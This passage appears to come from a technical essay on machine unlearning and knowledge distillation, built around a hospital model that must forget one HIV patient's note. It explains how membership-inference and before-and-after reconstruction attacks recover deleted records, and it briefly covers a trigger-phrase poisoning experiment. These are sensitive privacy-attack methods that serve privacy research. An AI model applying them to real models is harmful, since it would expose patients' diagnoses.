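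Tiwary and colleagues' remedy shows how little a test of answers can establish. The original model drafts each response, and the system rejects any draft that is much more probable under the original model than under the unlearned one. This matches retraining on auditability and resistance to membership tests. But the original model still writes the answers, and its weights retain all of the note's influence.

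The results of question-and-answer tests also depend heavily on wording. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions raised some scores on "unlearned" models tenfold. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents, criticizes weight-editing methods in general for relying on held-out questions to reveal any remaining knowledge.

Tests that average over many examples can also miss concentrated damage. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones example by example and found that the damage was concentrated near the forget set. For gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression, they prove that the extra error on another example grows with the square of the overlap between the two. If language models behave the same way, removing the note of one patient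 with HIV would most harm the model's predictions about other patients with HIV, but the average over the hospital's whole archive would barely change.

### Testing the measures

A measure of forgetting should at least distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't. Dorna and colleagues tested this by training 30 models on the facts about the removed TOFU authors, in varied formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. For each measure, they computed how often a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second. The result is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect measure.

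The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model needs to complete the rest exactly, scored 0.92, and three simple membership tests scored 0.92 or 0.93. Overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, probably the most intuitive measure, scored only 0.79, partly because an answer can match the wording of the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

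These figures are for models that either were trained on the facts or never were. An unlearned model was trained on them and then changed to remove them, and a measure that works well on the first two kinds of model can fail on this one. Dorna and colleagues therefore also tested how reliable the measures remained when they fine-tuned or compressed about 400 unlearned models, and the membership tests did poorly.

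### Membership inference by likelihood ratio

A note full of stock phrases is probable under any clinical model, while a note with a rare surname may be improbable even under a model that trained on it. The probability of a patient's note is therefore not enough to show whether the model trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, accounts for this by estimating what probability is normal for each record.

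1. Train many models by the same procedure on random samples of similar notes, so that about half of the models see the patient's note and half do not.
2. Compute the same score for the note under every model, such as its average log-probability per token.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each group's scores, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
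4. Compute the score $s$ for the model under test, and take the ratio of the two densities at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

5. Conclude that the note was in the training data if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold, chosen so that the test rarely flags notes that were not.

Say the models that saw the note average −1.80 and the others −1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A model that scores −1.85 gives a ratio of about 4.5, which is moderate evidence that it trained on the note.

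After unlearning, this version can go badly wrong. If gradient ascent has driven the score down to −2.60, the ratio is practically zero, and the test concludes with great confidence that the model never saw the note. But −2.60 is 13 standard deviations below what models without the note produce, so something has plainly happened to it. The fix is to put every model in the first group through the same unlearning method before fitting its distribution. That group's mean would then be near −2.60 too, and the ratio would point overwhelmingly the other way. (An auditor could run the same test on students by distilling one from every model in both groups.)

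LiRA takes a lot of compute because the auditor has to train dozens of models and run unlearning on half of them to examine a single one. Xu, Yue and colleagues say it is often impractical for language models in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most studies use tests that need less compute. A common one, min-k%, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text and needs no other models. It has no baseline for what is normal for that text, so it can't distinguish a memorised text from one that is easy to predict.

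Their own results show how misleading this can be. They report how often a forget text scores higher than a retain text on min-k%, where 50% would mean the two are indistinguishable. The figure was 71% for the original model and 17% after 100 successive removals by gradient difference at a high learning rate. The removed texts were then easier to identify than before, even though 17% looks like excellent privacy, because picking the text with the lower score is right 83% of the time. With plain gradient ascent, the figure fell to 26% and then rose to 75% after brief fine-tuning, although the model by then predicted only 2% of the forget set correctly.

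A weak test can also miss a few badly exposed people. *RULER* counts a method as passing if the membership test's average accuracy is within five percentage points of 50%. An attack that identifies 5 of 100 deleted records with certainty, but reveals nothing about the other 95, has a balanced accuracy of 52.5%, so the method would pass. The paper also cites Hayes and colleagues, who found that the usual membership tests can overestimate the protection unlearning gives.

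### Relearning

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the removed material returns. If the material comes back after very little training, this suggests that unlearning had only suppressed it.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the researchers made a model with six billion weights forget paper abstracts and code in 100 successive requests. Gradient ascent at a low learning rate reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief fine-tuning on the removed texts restored accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%, respectively. At a higher learning rate, both accuracies fell to zero and the same fine-tuning brought back only about 2%, so the model had permanently forgotten the texts along with everything else.

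A developer wants a permanent loss of accuracy on the forget set alone. The researchers never saw this in their main experiments, where relearning with even a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points. The relearning in that case used only unrelated text, which made the test much easier to pass.

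Fine-tuning on the removed texts teaches them to the model, so these recoveries don't prove that the texts were in the weights all along. With one variant of NPO, accuracy after relearning reached 83.8%, well above the original 78.9%, so at least some of the gain must have come from new learning. Related knowledge makes such learning faster. A hospital model that was never trained on the patient's note has still learned which drugs treat HIV and what a discharge summary looks like, and would need only a few steps to learn the rest.

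Relearning on unrelated text can't teach a model the removed abstracts, so it seems to avoid the objection. In one run it brought accuracy on the forget set from zero back to 66%, but this model had lost the ability to predict any text, and much of the 66% may be ordinary competence at scientific prose and code. The original model scored about the same on the retain set. Xu and colleagues compare the relearned model with the original, not with one retrained without the abstracts, so they can't tell whether it recovered the abstracts or only this general competence.

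The obvious control is to give a retrained reference the same fine-tuning. Dorna and colleagues do this, and divide the reference's gain by the unlearned model's gain:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained reference}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right).$$

Both models have the same related knowledge, so $R$ would be close to 1 if that knowledge explained all of the recovery. It was 0.48 for overlap with the correct answers, 0.43 for the truth ratio and 0.68 for extraction strength. At 0.5, the unlearned model regains twice as much as the reference from the same training. Some of this difference may arise because the unlearning method pushed the model below the reference's level, leaving it more to regain. I still expect much of the gap to come from information that unlearning did not remove.

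Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by never fine-tuning on the facts they test. They count information about a fact as removed only if the weights would have had the same distribution had the fact been different, for instance if a patient's HIV test had been negative instead of positive. To estimate whether this holds, they collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and have the model unlearn them all. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if they come back, they were still in the weights.

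One study tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. For facts from the model's original training, retraining the unlearned model restored accuracy on facts held out of the retraining to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This was true of all three methods when general ability stayed within 5% of its starting level.

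The result was very different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birthdays for invented people. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options gives at least 25% on this scale, so those methods had removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but TOFU also tests facts added by fine-tuning, so its scores may overstate how well the methods work. A hospital model trained on its notes several times in continued training probably falls between the two cases.

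To check the test, the researchers built a model that was certain to still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that a model stores one by one in separate places, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone. It also needs many independent facts, so it doesn't suit a single patient's note, where the facts predict one another. A hospital with many deletion requests could retrain the model on some of the deleted notes and check whether the other patients' diagnoses return.

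### Rounding the weights to four bits

In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported that quantising an unlearned model to 4-bit precision could restore much of what it had apparently forgotten, without fine-tuning or access to the removed data. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.02 apart, an original weight of 0.101 and an unlearned weight of 0.104 both round to 0.10, which erases the edit. Methods designed to preserve utility are the most vulnerable because they change the weights least.

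Later results make this effect of quantisation look less general. Dorna and colleagues quantised their unlearned TOFU models, all with about a billion weights, and scored each measure so that 1 meant no sign that the removed knowledge had returned. Overlap with the correct answers scored 0.93 and extraction strength scored 0.95, so the generated text hardly changed. The probability of the correct answer scored 0.60, and two of the membership tests scored 0.48. The removed material therefore returned more in the probabilities than in the text, which would matter to anyone using the quantised model for soft distillation.

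In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 100 rounds of gradient ascent reduced a model to zero accuracy. Quantisation restored none of it, but relearning brought the model back to 78%. The weights had presumably moved too far for rounding to undo the changes. Passing a quantisation test is therefore weak evidence of deletion. The test takes little compute and can check a light edit, and a hospital that runs 4-bit copies in its clinics should test those copies directly.

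### Traces inside the network

An unlearned model's outputs can match those of a model retrained without the deleted records even when its activations differ. *RULER* tests for this mainly with small classifiers trained on ten tabular datasets, where retraining is easy. For each deleted record, it computes the cosine similarity between the two models' activations just before the output layer, then subtracts the median similarity for retained records. If the unlearned model treats deleted records as the retrained one does, the result should be about zero.

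Four methods passed the usual output checks on average, with membership accuracy close to 50% and accuracy on retained data intact. But the activation gap was negative for every method at all three sizes of forget set, and statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations. The gaps are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, and 5 of the 12 change sign if the baseline is defined by the mean instead of the median. The paper does not show that someone who can only query such a classifier could exploit the difference.

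A second measure in *RULER* needs no retrained model. It ranks each deleted record's distance to its nearest retained neighbour against the same distances for retained records, and the expected value is 0.50. On photographs of faces, the rank was between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning, and none of the methods brought it back to 0.50. On a small language model trained on clinical notes, it was between 0.50 and 0.54 before unlearning, so there was little for the methods to remove. The evidence for hidden traces is therefore much stronger for faces than for medical notes, and nobody has yet run the comparison with a retrained reference on a large generative model like the hospital's.

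### Tests of a model's descendants

Xu and colleagues' survey lists 15 representative benchmarks for unlearning in language models, including TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. None of them tests a student model distilled from the model that learned the forget set. The OpenUnlearning suite's stress tests quantise and fine-tune the unlearned model, but they make both copies after unlearning, whereas the clinics' smaller model was made before the patient's request.

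Researchers could build such a benchmark from parts that already exist. They would distil one student from the original TOFU model and another from the retrained reference, using the same text for both and leaving out any text about the removed authors. Any difference between the students beyond normal run-to-run variation would be influence passed on through the teacher. The benchmark would also have to score methods that change the student itself.

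## Why correcting the source model leaves its students unchanged

The hospital group needed its first model only once, to produce training targets for the smaller model, which runs in the clinics without the first model. If the group unlearns the patient's note in the first model a year later, the smaller model stays the same because the clinics' computers never open the first model's file.

### From the record to the student's weights

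*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) traces a record's influence through distillation. The record changes the teacher's weights, the weights change the outputs stored for the student's training, and the outputs change the student's weights.

The chain rule from calculus gives the size of the combined effect. Suppose the teacher's training loss counts the record with an adjustable weight $w$, where 1 is normal and 0 leaves the record out. With $\theta_T$ for the teacher's weights, $y$ for its outputs on the student's training texts and $\theta_S$ for the student's weights,

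$$\frac{d\theta_S}{dw} = \frac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial w}.$$

The teacher's sensitivity to the record, $\partial\theta_T/\partial w$, is small when the teacher would have learned much the same thing from the other data. Researchers estimate this sensitivity with influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one training point were missing (*Distill on a Diet*, 2026).

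The outputs' sensitivity to the teacher, $\partial y/\partial\theta_T$, is small when the student's training texts don't elicit what the record changed. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) derives the exact result for linear classifiers. The student recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least as many training examples as weights. Otherwise, it learns only the part of those weights that affects the teacher's outputs on its examples (the projection onto the examples' span). For example, a teacher might have one weight for a common drug and one for a rare drug, with the record altering only the rare drug's weight. If the student's single training example mentions only the common drug, the student learns nothing about the record. If a second example mentions the rare drug, the student copies both weights, including the record's effect.

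Language models aren't linear, so the theorem gives no estimate for the clinics' model. Developers also can't easily tell which texts are safe, because a teacher's outputs on apparently unrelated examples can carry traces of a record, as the next section describes. If the developer stores only the highest probabilities at each position, as for Apertus, a change to the lower ones never reaches the student.

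The student's sensitivity to the outputs, $\partial\theta_S/\partial y$, is small when the affected outputs are a tiny share of its training data, when its loss gives them little weight, or when later training overwrites what it learned from them. In hard distillation the outputs are words, so a slight change in the teacher either changes a word or leaves the text the same. The product of derivatives is then meaningful only as an average over many generated texts.

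All three derivatives are taken at the moment of distillation and predict how a student would have turned out if the record had counted for less. Editing the teacher afterwards doesn't change the existing student, so the student's sensitivity to that edit is zero.

Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, measured what remains after such an edit in a simulation of a seven-billion-weight teacher and 50 smaller students that learned from one another's outputs. They gave one student training examples that paired a trigger phrase with a wrong answer, then corrected only the teacher, using SimNPO. Students that shared the teacher's base model still gave the wrong answer to 11.6% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 3.9% for students with a different base. Both figures were zero after full retraining. Each average covers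 25 students, so the one student that trained directly on the examples could account for up to four percentage points, enough to explain the 3.9% but not the 11.6%.

In this setup the students also teach the teacher, whose rate of wrong answers rose by as much as 24 percentage points in the ten rounds after the correction. The hospital would face the same relapse if it trained later versions of the first model on text from the clinics' model.

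### A teacher that stores an average

A small example shows how a student can retain information about deleted data. The teacher's training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 12, and it stores their mean, 6. The student copies the 6. When the owner of the 12 asks for its deletion, the developer retrains the teacher on 2 and 4. The teacher now stores 3, but the student still stores 6, which was calculated using the deleted 12.

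Anyone who has both models and knows that there were originally three records can recover the deleted one by turning the means back into totals:

$$3 \times 6 - 2 \times 3 = 12.$$

Before the deletion, both models stored 6, so access to both revealed no more than access to one. The developer then corrected only the teacher, which created the difference that exposes the deleted record. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) use a similar example with sums in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* to explain why deletion can harm the person who asked for it.

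With weight $w$ on the 12, the mean is $(6 + 12w)/(2 + w)$, and its derivative at $w = 1$ is 2. The other two factors in the derivative product are 1 because the student copies the teacher's number unchanged. The estimated effect of removing the record is therefore a drop of 2 in the student's number, but the true drop is 3. The estimate is rough because the record is a third of the data, and it would be much closer for one note among hundreds of thousands.

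A larger dataset also makes the subtraction less accurate. With 10,000 records and means rounded to two decimal places, the recovered value could be wrong by about 100. In real models, random variation between training runs has a similar effect to rounding. But a language model gives an attacker far more to compare than a single number.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines how deleting one person's record can also expose other people's. When the teacher stored 6, the average of three records, the person whose record was 2 could work out only that the other two added up to 16. After the deletion, the teacher stores 3, the average of the two remaining records, so the same person can work out that the other one is 4, even though its owner never requested a deletion.

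### What a before-and-after comparison discloses

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such comparisons for language models. The researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. Starting from the word "Turkey", they searched for the continuations whose probability had risen most. The second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. When they ran the same search on the updated model alone, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results.

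Deleting data gives an attacker the same two models as adding it, one with the data and one without it, but in the opposite order. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warn that the old model may remain available after a deletion because some users are slow to update and other parties may have copied it. An uncorrected student also preserves part of the old model's behaviour.

Several later studies assume that the deletion was perfect. Gao and colleagues retrained simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two, and recovered deleted sentences completely. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect recovery of deleted records from linear regression models.

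The result closest to the hospital's case comes from Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They compared a language model with one retrained without the forget set, and generated text by exaggerating the difference between the two. If $p$ is the old model's probability for a token and $p'$ the new model's, they score the token by

$$\log q = \log p' + s\,(\log p - \log p'),$$

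with $s$ above 1, and consider only tokens that the old model finds reasonably likely. Say the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.40 and "HIV" 0.30 as the next word in the patient's note, while the new model gives them 0.50 and 0.05. The old model alone would favour "diabetes". With $s = 2$, the score is proportional to $p^2/p'$, which is 0.32 for "diabetes" and 1.8 for "HIV", so the comparison picks out the deleted diagnosis.

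Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic clinical notes, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth or visit date. The old model alone reproduced 14% of the target texts exactly, the new model alone reproduced none, and the two together reproduced 21%. On news articles, comparing the two models raised exact recovery from 10% to 22% for a small model and from 38% to 44% for a seven-billion-weight model. The comparison helped most when the old model had memorised the text only moderately. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as had been deleted barely reduced the leak. Adding enough random noise during retraining did reduce it, but ruined the model's performance on the retained data.

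The attacker doesn't need the old model if they saved its logits before the deletion. An archive of teacher probabilities kept for training students would serve the same purpose for the texts it covers.

After approximate unlearning, an attacker may not even need the beginning of the note. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs removed text from the model's weights before and after unlearning. It finds the tokens whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, changed during unlearning, then assembles these tokens into sequences that were much more probable before unlearning than after. *TRACE* recovered in full 94% of the TOFU answers that a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model had unlearned with NPO.

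TRACE can't directly compare a teacher with a student of a different design, because their embeddings don't correspond. Wu and colleagues' method needs only probabilities, so it could work on any two models with the same vocabulary. The student would be a worse "before" model than an old copy of the teacher, since it differs in size and training. An attacker could allow for these differences by measuring the usual gap between the two models on similar, undeleted notes, then looking for notes to which the student gives an unusually high probability. Both studies compared versions of the same model, so they don't show how well this would work.

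People with legitimate access are best placed to try. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes users, who can only query a model, from collaborators, who hold its weights. It argues that either group can infer even perfectly unlearned text if it has access to both versions of the model. Clinic staff who have the student's weights and can query the hospital's corrected model would be in much the same position.

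### A limit set by the old teacher

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, seems more reassuring. Let $X$ record whether the patient's note was in the teacher's training data, $T$ be the teacher at the time of distillation, and $S$ the student. If the group made $S$ from $T$, using texts and random numbers that don't depend on $X$, then

$$I(X; S) \le I(X; T),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Jagielski and colleagues apply this to distillation: no attack on the student can beat the best attack on the teacher. If the best possible test on the teacher is right 60% of the time, no test on the student can do better, because anyone with the teacher could distil a student from it and run that test themselves. A particular imperfect test may still do better on the student, if distillation makes the information easier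 to find.

The limit on what the student can reveal comes from the old teacher, and correcting the teacher doesn't lower it. Even if the hospital has unlearned the note so well that the corrected teacher, $T'$, reveals nothing about it, the student still reveals as much as it did before. A clean test result for $T'$ therefore doesn't limit what the student can reveal.

The inequality doesn't limit what $S$ and $T'$ reveal together, either. The group computed $T'$ using the forget set or the retain set, so the corrected teacher contains new information about the data. In the toy example, the old teacher's 6 doesn't determine the deleted record, but 6 and 3 together do. Wu and colleagues recovered more from two models than from the old one alone in the same way.

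### What full removal means for a student

The standard for a student is a reference student, which the developer would make by repeating the distillation with the retrained reference as the teacher and the forget set left out of the training texts. The starting weights must also be free of the forget set's influence, since developers sometimes build a student from parts of the teacher. Exact and approximate removal are then defined as for a single model, but relative to the reference student. In the toy example, the reference student stores 3.

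*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) explains why correcting the student as well normally means retraining all of it. Every soft label came from the complete teacher, so a change to the teacher can alter all of them. The developer has to regenerate the labels and train again from the last saved state that no affected label had influenced, which is usually the beginning. A later section covers ways to reduce this retraining.

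*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives a broader definition, called "leave no trace". After a deletion, everything the data collector stores and everything it has sent to third parties should have the same joint probability distribution as if the person had never supplied the data. A system with a corrected teacher and an old student therefore fails, even if the teacher passes every test on its own.

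*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model, the remaining records can depend on the deleted ones. Even a freshly retrained model may then still carry information about what they deleted.

Stopping the student from reciting the note is a much weaker aim than removing the note's influence, as it is for the first model. A student that has never recited the note may still give the note's diagnosis a higher probability than the reference student would.

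### When the student also trained on the record

When developers distil on some of the teacher's own training data, as Panferov and colleagues did for Apertus, the note may also reach the student directly. If $w$ now scales the note in both datasets, the student's sensitivity has an extra term:

$$\frac{d\theta_S}{dw} = \frac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial \theta_S}{\partial w}.$$

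The data processing inequality no longer applies, because the student had access to the note itself. The student could therefore reveal more about the note than the teacher did. Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation does little to protect examples in the student's own training set.

The hospital group would have to correct the teacher and delete the note from the student's texts before distilling again. If it only deleted the note, the old teacher's outputs on other texts could still carry the note's influence. If it only corrected the teacher, the result would depend on the loss. A loss that includes some ordinary next-token prediction, as the Apertus students' did, would train the student directly on the note's actual words. A loss based only on KL divergence would train the student to match the corrected teacher's predictions at each point in the note. That should leave a much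 fainter trace, though the student's training would still differ from the reference student's.

The stored probabilities for the note's own text also need deleting. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds that a teacher has little or no effect on examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence, because its soft labels are then almost the same as the ordinary labels. If the teacher has memorised the note, the highest stored probability at each position would usually belong to the note's actual next word, so the archive would contain a nearly complete copy of the note.

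## What a teacher's probabilities reveal about its training records

If the hospital group had kept the patient's note and every copy of it out of the texts it used for distillation, the smaller model would have learned only from the teacher's predictions on other text. Developers have often relied on this separation to protect a teacher's training data, since a student can't memorise a record it never sees. Jagielski and colleagues found in a 2023 test that distillation protects the average record but gives some records very little protection.

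### Detecting a record through the student

The researchers used four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital discharge records (Texas-100). They split each one in two, trained teachers on the first part, and had the teachers produce soft labels for the second part. The students trained only on those labels. For the photographs, the teachers trained on 30,000 images and the students on 14,725 different ones, which remained after the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates. The models were small even for 2023. The language model had four layers, and the networks for shopping and hospital records had a single hidden layer.

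The researchers adapted LiRA to detect a teacher's training records through a student. LiRA compares a model's score for a record with the scores of "shadow" models, some trained on that record and some not. In the simpler version, the shadow models are teachers, and the attacker applies their typical scores directly to the target student. The stronger version also distils a student from each shadow teacher and uses the typical scores of these students instead. This requires access to the target student's training examples. Each attack used 100 shadow models, and the researchers ran it on more than 1,000 models to measure how often it was right about each record, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

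On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers. For many records, however, it worked nearly as well on a student that had never seen them. For the 5% of records that distillation protected least, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. Some of these records were probably already hard to detect in the teacher, so accuracy had little room to fall, but Jagielski and colleagues report that the group included records with very different levels of exposure. Records that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student, so the average offers little reassurance to a patient with an unusual note.

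The attack shows only that a record was in the training data. If the hospital had trained its model solely on notes from an HIV clinic, knowing this would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

### Traces in unrelated examples

Everything that a student knows about the teacher's records has to come from the soft labels. Jagielski and colleagues therefore built a second attack that uses only the teacher's predictions on the student's examples, and never queries any model on the record itself. For each of those examples, they estimated how the teacher's logit $s_i$ is distributed when the record is in its training data and when it isn't. They then multiplied the ratios of the two densities:

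$$\Lambda = \prod_i \frac{p_i^{\text{in}}(s_i)}{p_i^{\text{out}}(s_i)}.$$

Several examples can together provide useful evidence even if each one reveals little. If ten independent examples each give a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the product is about 2.6, which raises a probability of 50% to 72%.

The basic version of this attack did no better than guessing, because most of the student's examples are uninformative about any given record. Jagielski and colleagues made it work by keeping only the ten examples whose logits differed most between the two groups of shadow models, and by using the logit for the record's class instead of the example's own class. The attack could then tell with 73% accuracy, from the teacher's predictions on ten other images, whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot labeled "bird". Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others showed different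 things in similar reds, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability of "bird" that the teacher gave them. The attack reached 78% accuracy for a yellow car and 74% for a yellow truck, and nearly all the informative images for these were of the same class as the target.

In the same way, the patient's note might slightly raise the probability of "HIV" in other patients' notes that mention the same clinic or an uncommon drug. The experiment doesn't establish this for text, because the attack used 4,000 shadow models, which would have taken too much compute for the language models. On the other three datasets, even a weaker version with 100 shadow models did better than guessing.

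The attack worked better on the finished students than on the soft labels, even though the students had learned only from those labels. Training a student seems to gather scattered traces of the teacher's training records into a form that is easier to detect. The hospital would therefore keep the more vulnerable of the two if it deleted its archive of teacher probabilities but kept the smaller model.

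Detection also depends on which texts are used for distillation. When the researchers put the near-duplicate photographs back in the student's set, the teacher's records that closely resembled them became much easier to detect. In a hospital's archive, text copied forward from one note to the next would create such near-duplicates.

Distilling on completely different material made the leak worse. Jagielski and colleagues distilled their photograph teachers on images from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10, and detected more of the teachers' training records than before. The teachers were less certain about the unfamiliar images, and less certain predictions leave more room for small traces of the training records. When the researchers used only the images the teachers were most certain about, the leak shrank but was still larger than with the original kind of images.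 A hospital that distilled its clinical model on public news text to protect patients might run into the same problem.

### Recovering answers the student never saw

A student can also learn what the teacher memorised about a record, at least in simple settings. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on randomly labelled data, so a model could know the right answer only by memorising it. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the data and tested them on the rest.

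The simplest example uses points on a plane, each with one of three labels chosen at random. The teacher learned every label, and each student trained on 60% of the points. Students trained on the plain labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly what guessing would give. Students trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each label, got about 50% right. With 20 possible labels instead of three, the scores were 6% with plain labels and 66% with soft labels.

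A plain label gives only the answer at one point, while a soft label also shows how close that point is to the teacher's boundaries between classes. Training shaped those boundaries to fit every point the teacher memorised, including those held out from the student. A student that reproduces the boundaries closely enough also classifies the held-out points correctly.

For a linear teacher with two classes, complete recovery depends on two limits. As in Phuong and Lampert's result, the student can recover the teacher's $d$ weights once it has at least $d$ training examples. If it sees a fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ records, this means $\rho n \ge d$. A linear teacher can memorise random labels for at most about $2d$ records, by a theorem due to Cover. The student therefore recovers every held-out label when

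$$\frac{d}{\rho} \le n \le 2d.$$

With 1,600 weights and a student that sees 80% of the records, this happens when the dataset has between 2,000 and 3,200 records. At 2,000, the student trains on 1,600 records and can also predict the random labels of the other 400. In the experiments, the limits were about 2,020 and 3,140. If the student sees less than half of the records, no dataset size satisfies both conditions, but the student can still do better than guessing. More classes widen the range, because each soft label then contains more numbers and the teacher has more weights for memorising records.

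Networks with a hidden layer behaved less predictably. Some students memorised the soft labels and did better than guessing on the held-out records, but never matched the teacher. In other runs, accuracy stayed at an intermediate level for a while, then jumped to 100% on both the training and the held-out records when the student learned the teacher's whole function.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested data with a real pattern. Their teacher was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. On this task, networks first memorise their examples and discover the rule only much later, so the researchers could stop a teacher while it was still relying on memorised examples. They then trained students on part of the teacher's data, using soft labels at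 temperature 10. The students did better on the teacher's other training pairs than on pairs that no model had trained on. With enough of the data, they got all of the teacher's remaining training pairs right, but did no better than the teacher on the pairs new to both. Learning general arithmetic would have helped equally with both kinds of pair, so the difference must come from the teacher's training records.

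The test closest to the patient's case used GPT-2, an early language model, as a classifier. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20% of the sequences gave the right class for 21% of the remaining sequences. Students trained on 50% and 80% of the sequences got 52% and 65% of the rest right. Guessing would get 0.1% right. For a hospital, this would be like giving the student a patient's name and date of birth and getting the diagnosis back, even though the student never trained on any note about that patient.

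The conditions strongly favoured recovery, however. The teacher went through its data 100 times and had only the random classes to learn. The student had the same design and the same pretrained weights, and every soft label covered all 1,000 classes at temperature 20. Even then, Behrens and Zdeborová found no setting in which a GPT-2 student recovered the teacher completely.

### Temperature and small probabilities

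Raising the temperature makes a student reveal more about the teacher's records, within the range that keeps the student accurate. Jagielski and colleagues compared students distilled at temperatures of 4 and 0.1, allowing their attack to wrongly flag one in 1,000 records. The attack detected about four times as many of the teacher's records at the higher temperature, although the students were about equally accurate. The effect was much larger on the modular addition task, where a student's performance at temperature 0.1 no longer depended on which teacher had produced its labels.

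The reason is that low temperatures erase the small probabilities. With the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example, temperature 0.1 gives the second token a probability of about two in a billion, so the soft label is practically a plain one. Extremely high temperatures also destroy information, because all the probabilities become nearly equal. This may explain why Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had reported the opposite effect in 2021. They used temperatures of up to 10 and their students became less accurate, which Jagielski and colleagues think could account for the lower leakage. (Verbatim recall also responds in the opposite way, as the next section describes.)

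Lowering the temperature protects only the student. Anyone with the archived soft labels can still recover the differences between the original logits, apart from rounding, by taking the labels' logarithms and multiplying by the temperature.

Storing only the highest probabilities, as Panferov and colleagues did for Apertus, might help more. Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest values in each soft label to zero and found that students recovered fewer held-out records. Where a student would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely, removing even one value out of 100 greatly reduced recovery. They suggest that students trained on truncated labels may not recover memorised records, but they didn't test this on a language model that predicts text. If "HIV" is among the 256 most likely tokens at some position in another patient's note, the Apertus method would still store its probability,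 including any increase due to the deleted note.

Another of their tests suggests that filtering the student's texts by topic offers weak protection. They removed every example of one class from a student's training data, and the student still did well on held-out records of that class. It did badly only when they also removed the class's entries from the soft labels of the remaining examples. Hinton and colleagues' student similarly learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one, but in this test the labels were random, so there was no general category to learn.

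### Six ways of distilling a language model

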